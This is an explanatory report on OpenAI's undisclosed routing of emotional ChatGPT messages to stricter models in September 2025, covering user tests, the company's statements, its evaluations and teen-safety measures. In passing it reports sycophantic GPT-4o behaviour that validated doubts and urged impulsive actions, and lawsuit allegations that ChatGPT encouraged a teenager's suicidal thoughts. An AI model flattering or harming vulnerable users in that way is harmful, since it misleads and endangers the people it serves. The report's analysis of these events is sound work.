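# ChatGPT's undisclosed switching of emotional conversations to stricter models, September 2025

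## How users found the switching and what OpenAI confirmed

In late September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that a stricter model sometimes answered their emotional or personal messages instead of the model they had selected. The selected model could return for the next reply, and ChatGPT did not notify them of the switch. That same weekend, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the company was testing a safety router, software that switches models when it classifies a message as sensitive. Many subscribers were angry, partly because OpenAI had not told them and partly because they were fond of GPT-4o, a model the company had already taken away from them once that summer.

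### The model picker and the GPT-5 router

A language model writes ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI offers several models, which differ in speed, tone and how much reasoning they do before answering. Paying subscribers choose among them in the model picker, a menu at the top of the chat screen. Someone who picks GPT-4o expects it to reply until they pick another model.

By the summer of 2025, ChatGPT's model menu offered names like GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, called it notoriously bad design. Many people stayed on the default, GPT-4o, which was by then a year old, and never used the newer reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

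GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, was meant to fix this. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, OpenAI's technical description of the release, GPT-5 combines a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that selects between them in real time. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training it on signals from use, including when people switch models by hand. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's guide for people using ChatGPT at work, told readers they no longer needed to choose the right model.

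In August, ChatGPT was already switching models in the background for users who let it choose, mainly according to how hard their questions were. The safety router used the same mechanism for a different purpose, and it also switched models for users who had picked one themselves.

On the day GPT-5 came out, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT with no transition period, and old GPT-4o conversations now opened in GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the campaign to keep it. Users reacted fiercely. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety and depression. A broken router added to the anger. The router, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called the "autoswitcher", had failed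 on launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was.

Altman relented the next day and promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. He also said OpenAI would make it clearer which model was answering, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). By 12 August, GPT-4o was back in the picker by default for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

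In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and posts about emotional attachment to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o appeared in May 2024. The timing suggests a link, but the study does not make a formal causal claim, and people who post on Reddit are not typical users. The paper also cites OpenAI's figure that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues, though that still represents a great many people because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

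### Why OpenAI was under pressure, and what it announced

OpenAI had its own reasons to worry about GPT-4o. In late April 2025, it withdrew an update to the model within days because the new version flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It conceded that it had failed to announce the update properly and promised to communicate future changes to its models "whether 'subtle' or not".

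On 26 August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco Superior Court over the death of their son Adam, who had died by suicide in April at the age of 16. Adam had used GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) summarizes the parents' allegations that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) covers a court filing from that November in which the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

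On 2 September, a week after the suit, OpenAI published its plans for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company said it would "soon begin to route some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Its only example was a conversation in which its system detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI explained that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts.

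The plan was public more than three weeks before anyone complained about it. On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews new safety features for ChatGPT* (2025) described it as an upgrade to the GPT-5 router. OpenAI did not give a start date or say what users would see when a switch happened. Its example was acute distress. The phrase "some sensitive conversations" covers more than that, but a reader would have pictured someone in a crisis, and most subscribers would not have thought it applied to them.

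OpenAI also did not announce the start of the test in its *ChatGPT release notes*, where it normally lists product changes. The notes have entries for ten separate days in September 2025, on matters as small as the voice feature's response time and the arrival of a cheap subscription in Indonesia. None of them is about the safety router, which first appears in the notes on 3 October.

### The weekend of 27 September

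Accounts differ on where the discovery began. Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (30 September 2025) traces the first complaints to Reddit. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, also found many Reddit threads, many of them by paying users who objected to losing their chosen model whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive. But *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), by a user who signs as Lex, treats a thread posted on X on Saturday 27 September as the first public disclosure, because it identified the switching in the data that ChatGPT sends to the browser, along with a model name, gpt-5-chat-safety, that nobody had seen in OpenAI's documentation.

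These versions are compatible, because people can notice a change in a chatbot's tone and complain about it on Reddit before someone else works out the cause. Tech Edition doesn't date the earliest Reddit complaint, so the order is unclear.

It is also unclear when the routing began. Nield and Tech Edition both place the new safeguards in September without naming a day. Rebecca Bellan reported in TechCrunch on 29 September that the test started "over the weekend", when people noticed it (*OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, reprinted by BusinessGhana). The router may have been running on some accounts before then.

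Two complaints on OpenAI's developer forum do report a visible sign of a switch. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a subscriber describes emotional and creative conversations in which the picker still showed GPT-4o, but a label on the reply named GPT-5 and the tone was more filtered. That fits the safety router well. *There’s been no official announcement, no consent* also reports GPT-5 listed under the answers, but more than 90% of the time, which is far too often for a system that reacts only to sensitive messages and looks more like a fault or some other change. Neither complaint can be tied firmly to that weekend. The label may have been the display that Altman had promised in August. If so, some users could have discovered a switch afterward by looking under the reply, although nothing told them why it had happened and the picker still showed their original choice.

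### Turley's statement

Turley replied on X. Lex dates the reply to 28 September, the day Willison (2025) reproduced it on his blog. Wu, who uses Coordinated Universal Time, dates it to 27 September, and time zones probably explain the difference. On either date, OpenAI responded within about a day of the thread that Lex credits.

He began by acknowledging "the strong reactions to 4o responses" and said that OpenAI had started testing a new safety routing system. He did not say how many people were in the test. Bellan also quotes him as saying that the company wanted to "learn from real-world use before a wider rollout".

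Turley said that "sensitive and emotional topics" triggered the router. He presented this as something OpenAI had already mentioned, evidently meaning the post of 2 September. The technology site The Decoder read it as an extension from moments of acute distress to any conversation that touched on emotions. Given what users had been led to expect, that reading is fair, because a bereavement or a quarrel with a friend is an emotional topic that people discuss without being in danger. Turley did not say where the line lay, and heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a subject had to be. Users soon tried to find out by testing their own prompts.

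The router switched models for one message at a time, after which the model the user had selected could answer again. This limited how much of a conversation the stricter model took over, but it also meant that the two models could alternate, so the voice could change from one reply to the next with no obvious cause.

Finally, Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked", but users had no reason to ask unless they already suspected a switch. Because ChatGPT routed each message separately, the model the user had selected may well be the one that answers a harmless question like "which model are you?" Turley did not explain whether ChatGPT would then name that model or the one that had written the previous reply.

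Turley compared the switching to the way ChatGPT already sent harder questions to reasoning models. He said the aim in both cases was to give answers in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The comparison accurately describes how the switching works, but it answers the complaints less well, because users who select GPT-4o have not left the choice of model to OpenAI, as users on GPT-5's automatic setting have.

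Accounts differed on which model took over. Bellan named GPT-5 Thinking, which matches the September post. Users named gpt-5-chat-safety, as did BleepingComputer, a security news site, in a report that reappeared as Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*. Turley's statement fits both, since he described "a reasoning model or GPT-5 designed to handle these contexts with extra care", but it did not mention the name gpt-5-chat-safety. The word "chat" suggests a fast conversational model rather than a reasoning one, but a name is weak evidence of how a model works.

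Nield, Tech Edition and BleepingComputer all reported that users could not turn the routing off. This also applied to paying subscribers. On 29 September OpenAI introduced parental controls for teenagers' accounts, and much of the press covered these controls and the routing together. Tech Edition wrote the next day that it was unclear whether OpenAI would ever let users manage the safety router.

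## What users' own tests recorded

Users could test the router themselves because ChatGPT's servers send the browser data that the page doesn't display. Each reply comes with a field called `model_slug`, which names the model that wrote it. Anyone with a desktop browser can read this field by opening the developer tools and looking in the network tab, which lists what the page sends and receives.

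### What the browser data contained

On 28 September, Lex published three of these fields as they appeared after a switch. The first, `is_autoswitcher_enabled`, had the value `true`, so automatic switching was on. The second, `auto_switcher_race_winner`, had the value `autoswitcher`, which Lex took to mean that the switcher had made the choice. The third, `model_slug`, had the value `gpt-5-chat-safety`.

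The third field, the model name, is the only one that links a switch to safety. Altman also used "autoswitcher" for GPT-5's ordinary router, as Willison recorded, so the first two fields might look the same when ChatGPT sends a hard maths question to a reasoning model. The model name is OpenAI's own label, and it doesn't show why the switch happened or how much the two models differed.

Still, it was much better evidence than the tone of a reply. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of how customers might detect that a provider has swapped one language model for another, explains why detection is hard. Customers cannot inspect the model or the machines that run it, and a provider can make a swap even harder to detect by mixing replies from both models. The study is about companies that hide a swap from people who buy access for their own software, and nothing suggests that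 OpenAI mixed models to avoid detection. But per-message routing produces the same kind of mixture, and a user who judged by tone alone could easily mistake ordinary variation in one model's replies for a switch, or miss a real one.

Users who knew about it had an easier way to check which model had answered. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes* reports that, after a small change in August 2025, ChatGPT displayed the model's name when a user hovered over the Regenerate button. In October, a subscriber wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that hovering over a tiny information icon on the desktop site revealed GPT-5, but that they had found no such indicator in the mobile app.

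Asking ChatGPT which model was replying, as Turley had suggested, turned out to be the weakest method. The subscriber's complaint appears in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a thread begun by Diana (2025), where another participant quoted OpenAI's help article. In the article, OpenAI warned that a reply's references to its own model "can be mistaken or generic" and called the note under the reply "the source of truth".

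### Lex's 48 exchanges

Lex's evidence comes from one conversation of 48 exchanges with "Nexus", a persona that ChatGPT had taken on at Lex's request. Lex recorded which model answered each time. The test confirms the switching, but Lex had selected GPT-5 Auto, which already lets ChatGPT choose between models. The test therefore doesn't cover the case that angered people most, in which a subscriber had picked GPT-4o.

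The model gpt-5-chat-safety wrote 23 of the 48 replies. Lex took the messages that had prompted these replies and sorted them by intent, with help from DeepSeek V3.1, a language model running on Lex's own hardware. Lex concluded that the router reacted to "any prompt containing emotional or persona-based context".

Lex sorted only the messages that caused a switch, and couldn't learn what set them apart without sorting the other 25 in the same way. Lex had also settled on the theory before DeepSeek received any data. Near the end of the conversation, Lex presented the theory to ChatGPT, which produced a long reply supporting it and describing how such a router would work. That reply is not evidence for the theory, because the model that writes a reply has no access to the system that selected it.

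Lex's first example of a rerouted message is "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus." The message shows no obvious distress, and Lex calls it the most direct evidence that the router switched models too readily. Lex's write-up omits the flirtatious role-play from ChatGPT that came just before it. The sexual undertone, rather than affection as such, may have triggered the switch. gpt-5-chat-safety then continued the flirtation, which is odd for a model with a reputation for strictness.

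Lex asked what ChatGPT thought about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks, and that question stayed on GPT-5. Lex then asked how the views of "the language model" and "Nexus" on the subject would differ, and this message also went to gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex's explanation is that companies treat questions about an AI's own nature as sensitive, since the answers can mislead people about what the system is, and that the safety model was better trained to recite standard disclaimers. That is a reasonable guess about the motive, but the reply gave both views as requested, and the one in Nexus's voice imagined AI as a potential "partner species".

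### The matched pair

Lex's best evidence is a pair of requests for ChatGPT to condense its previous answer. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed on GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which adds praise and the persona's name, went to gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex treats this as concrete proof that the router responded to the personal framing rather than the task.

As an experiment, the pair has several problems. Praise and the name changed together, so it cannot separate their effects. The two requests also referred to different replies and came at different points in the conversation, the switched one in sixth place and the plain one in twelfth. And Lex sent each of them only once. Other messages from the same conversation make the result look less tidy:

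| Place in the conversation | Message | Model that answered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Tell me some amazing facts about language models!" | gpt-5-chat-safety |
| 6 | "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." | gpt-5-chat-safety |
| 7 | "Yes, one sentence version, Nexus!" | gpt-5 |
| 8 | "That's pretty awesome." | gpt-5 |
| 12 | "Distil that last reply for me." | gpt-5 |
| 18 | "Now from the Persona perspective." | gpt-5-chat-safety |
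| 19 | "Distil it." | gpt-5-chat-safety |
| 42 | "Now provide the answer as your Persona." | gpt-5 |

"Distil it" caused a switch even though it contains no praise or name and is plainer than the request that stayed on GPT-5. The seventh message, which used the name without praise, did not cause a switch, and neither did the eighth, which had praise without the name. Perhaps the combination matters, but that would not explain the fifth message, which contains no name, persona or affection. Two requests for an answer in the persona's voice, the eighteenth and forty-second messages, had opposite results, so including a persona did not always cause a switch.

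It is easy to find patterns in only 48 messages. Lex used the word "amazing" in five of them, and gpt-5-chat-safety answered all five. This is probably a coincidence, even though "amazing" predicted that model's replies more consistently in this sample than the persona did.

The router may have taken earlier messages into account. On 2 September, OpenAI said its existing router chose a model "based on the conversation context". If the safety router worked the same way, "Distil it" could have caused a switch because it referred to a reply in Nexus's voice. But the plain request in Lex's pair also followed a reply that was partly in that voice. ChatGPT's saved preferences from older chats cast Nexus as a romantic partner, and these may also have influenced the router. Chance is another possibility, since OpenAI was still running a test and may have varied the settings.

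To separate these explanations, someone would need to send each wording many times from several accounts, in fresh conversations with ChatGPT's memory off, changing one element at a time. Lex's single conversation cannot do that. Its 23 switches in 48 exchanges also can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users met the router, because Lex was choosing messages to probe it. If Lex copied the fields correctly, the conversation does show that the router produced false positives, treating harmless messages as sensitive and switching models. The Decoder found that other users had confirmed similar results.

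### What OpenAI had described, and what set the router off

The September announcement described the trigger as acute distress, while Turley's statement described it as "sensitive and emotional topics." The messages that caused a switch for Lex give a third description. Lex argues that the three contradict one another and that OpenAI stretched a narrow policy after users caught it.

OpenAI's announcement gave acute distress as an example, introduced with the words "like when". Lex is therefore wrong to say the company claimed the router would intervene *only* in acute distress. In the help article in Diana's thread, the trigger is sensitive topics, and acute distress is again an example, given in brackets.

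Turley's phrase is broad enough to cover the affectionate message to Nexus. It covers a request for facts about language models only if the router judged the conversation as a whole. His wording allows for that, because in the text Willison reproduced, a switch may occur "when conversations touch on" such topics. So Lex has not shown that OpenAI contradicted itself. The stronger complaint is that even a user who had read both texts would not have expected a different model to answer "Distil it".

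Lex also accuses OpenAI of breaking a principle Altman set out on 16 September, that adults who ask for flirtatious talk should get it. The test is poor evidence for this, since Lex asked for flirtation and got it from both models, though a switch may have changed the quality of the reply.

Warm messages to a persona may have counted as sensitive because OpenAI was concerned about users becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. A document that OpenAI dated 27 October 2025, and that Willison (2025) came across in November, introduced a test category called "emotional reliance", which covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. This explanation assumes that OpenAI already had the concern in September. The document is also about testing what models write, and it does not list affection as a trigger for the router.

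### A second model, and reports from the forum

Emotion may not have been the only trigger. The Decoder reported that a second model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, seemed to take over when a message might be asking for something illegal. This fits complaints Nield found about switches on "legally sensitive" topics. If the reports are right, Turley had described only part of the system. But The Decoder published no example prompts for this model, and no test like Lex's shows what triggered it.

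Several people posted their own results on OpenAI's developer forum, mostly without full conversations, and nobody has checked these reports. The most methodical, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, includes instructions for reproducing the switch. The user selects GPT-4o, writes about subjects such as memory or identity in an artistic or emotionally intense way, and waits until a note under a reply names GPT-5. This covers the GPT-4o case that Lex's test leaves out. The post doesn't include exact prompts and gives the timing of the switch only as "at some point", so another user who saw no switch could not tell whether the report was wrong or their own prompts had been too mild.

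Some reports do not fit Turley's account of a temporary, per-message switch. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber describes long conversations that moved to a restricted GPT-5 and stayed there, even when the subscriber changed the subject or picked another model. A fictional scenario about company politics triggered one such switch. OpenAI's support staff told the subscriber that this was part of a safety routing test, but the subscriber suspected a bug that the company had not noticed. Either explanation could be true. A router that takes earlier messages into account might switch again on every new message, which would look the same to the user as a lock.

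In *There’s been no official announcement, no consent*, other subscribers said they got a model called "thinking mini" whichever model they selected. One subscriber could reach GPT-5 Instant only by choosing the Thinking model and then skipping its reasoning. That also points to a fault. Another participant guessed that most such posts came from bots with an agenda. A subscriber replied that she was a nurse who was simply fond of GPT-4o.

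Diana scored GPT-4o's fiction from before and after about 9 October on seven qualities, including subtext and emotional layering, and the score fell from 14 out of 14 to 4. She knew which text was which when she scored them, and she did not record the model name for either. Others in the thread believed a switch caused the drop, but a change to GPT-4o or ordinary variation between stories could also explain it.

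OpenAI's silence in these threads does not indicate whether the reports are accurate. A participant in *Complaints about secretly switching models* pointed out that the forum is for software developers and that the ChatGPT team does not monitor it.

According to The Decoder, users were still reporting switches by the time of GPT-5.1, after venting about work, writing romantic language or describing violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. In *Issue: Silent model downgrade*, a 2026 forum thread, a subscriber paying for a Pro model used the browser's network log to argue that a smaller model was answering. That complaint was not about emotional messages.

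## OpenAI's distress and teen-safety measures, and their measured results

OpenAI built the safety router for people in distress, as part of a larger programme. In late August 2025, the week the Raines sued, the company wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly give someone a suicide hotline when they first mentioned intent, then answer less safely many messages later.

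### The 120-day plan

On 2 September, OpenAI published a plan to help more people in crisis, make emergency services and experts easier to reach, connect users with people they trust, and protect teenagers. The two product changes it described in detail were parental controls and the routing of sensitive messages to reasoning models. OpenAI preferred reasoning models for these messages because it trains them with a method called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the company's written safety rules and works through them before it answers.

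Two groups of experts advised OpenAI. The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI included specialists in youth development, mental health and how people use computers. The Global Physician Network had more than 250 doctors, over 90 of whom had already contributed to research on how the models should behave in mental health conversations. OpenAI made the final decisions. It later said that mental health experts had guided its changes, but did not say whether they had helped decide which messages the router should send to stricter models.

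### Teenagers' accounts and adults' messages

OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September, amid the anger about routing. It developed them with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that publishes age ratings for entertainment, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager first agree to link their accounts. ChatGPT then automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only the parent can switch this filter off. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice and memory. If the teenager unlinks the account, these settings no longer apply, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

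OpenAI also began alerting parents. If its software detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI had said it might involve law enforcement in a rare emergency when it could not reach a parent. It expected some false alarms but preferred them to not alerting parents. The reviewers could catch some of these before OpenAI contacted a parent. Nobody could check the router's decisions this way, because it had to pick a model before ChatGPT could reply.

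Altman explained the reasoning behind the teenage measures in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (16 September 2025). For teenagers, OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. For adults, it would follow an internal motto, "Treat our adult users like adults", and allow as much freedom as it could without causing harm. For example, ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even in creative writing.

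OpenAI was building software to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, so that it could apply different rules to teenagers and adults. When a user's age was in doubt, ChatGPT would apply the teenage rules. Adults could prove their age to have the adult rules applied instead, in some cases with an identity document. Altman conceded that adults would lose some privacy but thought the tradeoff worthwhile.

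The safety router applied to adults as well as teenagers. Turley's statement, as Willison reproduced it, contains no age limit, and the age prediction system was not yet running. OpenAI's October overview, *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), lists the router among its general safety measures and covers young people separately. Proving their age would therefore not have exempted adults from being switched to another model.

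### The change of 3 October

On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster GPT-5 model that answers without extended reasoning, and began sending sensitive messages to it. OpenAI trained the updated model to recognize distress, calm a conversation down and point people to crisis services. Reasoning models can be slow to reply, which matters to someone in a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5 Instant now performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on these messages and could answer them more quickly.

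The new rule applied to anyone who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning, including GPT-4o. In September, OpenAI had justified the router by the advantages of reasoning models. By October it was sending messages to GPT-5 Instant, which skips the reasoning, so the justification for overriding a user's choice of GPT-4o became the extra training GPT-5 Instant had received. OpenAI published no figures with its claim that GPT-5 Instant now performed as well as the reasoning models, and the evaluations it released later that month include no score for GPT-5 Thinking.

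### The evaluations of 27 October

Those evaluations appeared in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and a technical companion, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). They mainly compare the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI estimated that the newer version gave 65 to 80% fewer substandard answers in mental health conversations.

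OpenAI counted an answer as substandard if it did not fully comply with the company's guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations. OpenAI wrote the guides with clinicians' advice and used them both to train the model and to grade it, so the results show how well the model learned OpenAI's rules. OpenAI did not report whether the people in these conversations fared better afterward.

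| | Psychosis, mania and related conditions | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in substandard answers in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Automated test score, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
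| Clinicians' ratings: fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

Each automated test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations. A language model graded the replies, and the score is the share it found acceptable. In the addendum's more exact figures, the two largest gains were from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health.

Those jumps probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, which makes those models look worse than they are in everyday use. OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary conversations. The estimates from real use avoid this problem, but they depend on finding very rare conversations, which OpenAI called difficult. On a separate test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% with the October model.

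The clinicians' comparison is more relevant to people who had chosen GPT-4o. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 answers to serious mental health conversations and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI gave only the relative reduction, so a fall of 40% could mean that undesired answers went from 50% to 30% of the total, or from 10% to 6%.

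None of these results test the September router. Comparing the August and October default models shows the effect of retraining one model, whereas the router decided when a different model should answer. In September, the router was also sending messages to other models. The 65% fall for self-harm might include some effect from routing. OpenAI attributed that fall to the improved model together with "additional safeguards", without separating their effects, and elsewhere in the same document it listed rerouting as one of its recent measures.

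The clinicians' ratings partly support the router, because from 3 October it would have given a GPT-4o user in real distress an answer from the model that clinicians preferred. But OpenAI has not published a proper test of the router. Such a test would compare similar conversations, including harmless ones, with the router on and off, and examine how distressed people react when ChatGPT's voice changes halfway through.

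### How many switches could be warranted

OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the router switches harmless messages or how often it misses someone in distress. The closest it came was a footnote to the October evaluations about its system for finding unsafe conversations. OpenAI wrote that it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of these conversations, and compared this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

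The same arithmetic applies to a router. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in every million. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these and misfires on only 1% of the rest. Both rates are invented for the example:

- Of the 500 true cases, it flags 475 and misses 25.
- Of the other 999,500 messages, it flags 9,995.
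- It flags 10,470 messages in total, and 475 / 10,470 is about 4.5%.

Under 5% of the switches would be warranted, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all messages correctly. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages instead, about a third of its switches would be warranted. For half of them to be warranted, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 2,100.

The result depends heavily on what the router is supposed to catch. Turley's "sensitive and emotional topics" are much more common than suicidal thoughts. If the target were the 1.9% of messages that OpenAI classes as companionship or social and emotional issues, the same detector would switch almost three times as many messages, and about 65% of those switches would be correct. The broader target makes the router look more accurate because it counts as correct many switches that users who were never in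 danger would call mistakes.

A company might reasonably accept many false positives to avoid missing one suicidal person, because an unwanted change of tone does most people little harm, while a missed case could end in death. Still, the arithmetic shows that we should expect even a good detector of rare events to flag harmless cases like the ones Lex gave.

### Empathy and caution in GPT-4o and later models

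Many users who disliked the switching said the newer models had less empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested that claim on GPT-4o and two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 emotionally difficult conversations, including ones about bereavement, panic attacks and a lonely retiree's growing dependence on the chatbot. The researchers ran each conversation five times on each model, which produced 2,100 answers. A language model scored these from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

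The average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, with no statistically significant difference. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis, scoring 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41, but GPT-4o was better at avoiding harmful or overreaching advice, scoring 9.70 to GPT-5-mini's 9.28.

The gaps were larger in single conversations. When a 17-year-old began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, however, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for safe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. If the same pattern held for the models in ChatGPT, switching a GPT-4o user to a newer model would make ChatGPT more likely to recognize an emergency but also more likely to give advice better left to a doctor.

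Keeman and Keeman had expected GPT-4o to score highest on empathy, which makes the result more credible. But Michael Keeman's company owns the scoring system, and nobody has checked its scores against human clinicians' scores. All three models scored close to 9 out of 10 for empathy, so the scale left little room to tell them apart. Users may also have missed GPT-4o for its humour, rhythm or familiarity, none of which is empathy in the clinical sense.

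The study did not test the router, because the researchers used the models through OpenAI's API, where one model answered each conversation from start to finish. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than the ones ChatGPT switched to in September and October 2025.

### Later measures

By 2026, OpenAI was working more on how ChatGPT uses a person's earlier messages. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published on 14 May 2026, describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about worrying things a user said in previous conversations. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. They can lead it to answer more carefully when a question looks innocent by itself.

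OpenAI reported that when the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe answers in its difficult test cases rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It again left out the starting rates. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. OpenAI never published a similar check on side effects for the router. Its release testing has also become more realistic. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on mental health tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad answers.

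OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026 and ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of protections and study features for accounts known or suspected to belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, repeating its earlier tests after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. A year earlier, a director at Common Sense Media had called the parental controls "a good starting point".

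Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but the alerts to parents mostly failed. Testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent without triggering an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered one. ChatGPT also failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. Accounts registered to adults never changed to the teenage version, even after the tester claimed to be 13.

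The Youth AI Safety Institute is partly funded by AI companies whose products it evaluates, though it says they have no influence on its results. It found that ChatGPT did not flag explicit signs of trouble, even though OpenAI had said it would rather err toward false alarms. Adults had complained of the opposite problem with the router, that it was too quick to treat harmless messages as signs of trouble.

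### Whether distress routing still operates

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, to reasoning models, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, this also ended distress routing for these users. OpenAI defended the change by pointing to better safety scores for GPT-5.2 Instant, their new default. The change may have made little difference to them, because OpenAI had already been sending sensitive messages to an Instant model since 3 October.

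The router stayed on for Plus and Pro subscribers, but on 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the model that most of the angry users had wanted the router to let them keep using. OpenAI's 2026 help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes automatic switching only for complex tasks, and says users can turn it off. Neither that page nor the May announcement about sensitive conversations mentions distress routing. OpenAI does not seem to have announced an end to distress routing for paying subscribers, so it is unknown whether it still runs on their accounts.

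## The complaints about secrecy and paternalism, and the replies

Critics of the router objected that OpenAI had not told users when it switched models, that subscribers could not keep the model they were paying to choose, and that the company was treating healthy adults as if they were at risk. Angry posts often combined these objections, but a good answer to one may not address the others. For example, OpenAI could have sound reasons for overriding a user's choice of model but no good reason to hide the switch.

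### Disclosure

Altman himself had raised expectations of transparency. On 8 August 2025, the day after GPT-5's router failed at launch, he posted a list of changes that Willison (2025) reproduced. He promised to make it "more transparent about which model is answering a given query", with no exception for sensitive queries. Days later, OpenAI added the hover display that The Decoder described. If that display also worked for safety switches, OpenAI had technically kept Altman's promise, but only for people who thought to check each reply.

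The main defence was that OpenAI had announced the routing on 2 September. But a subscriber who had read the announcement still would not know whether GPT-4o had written a given reply.

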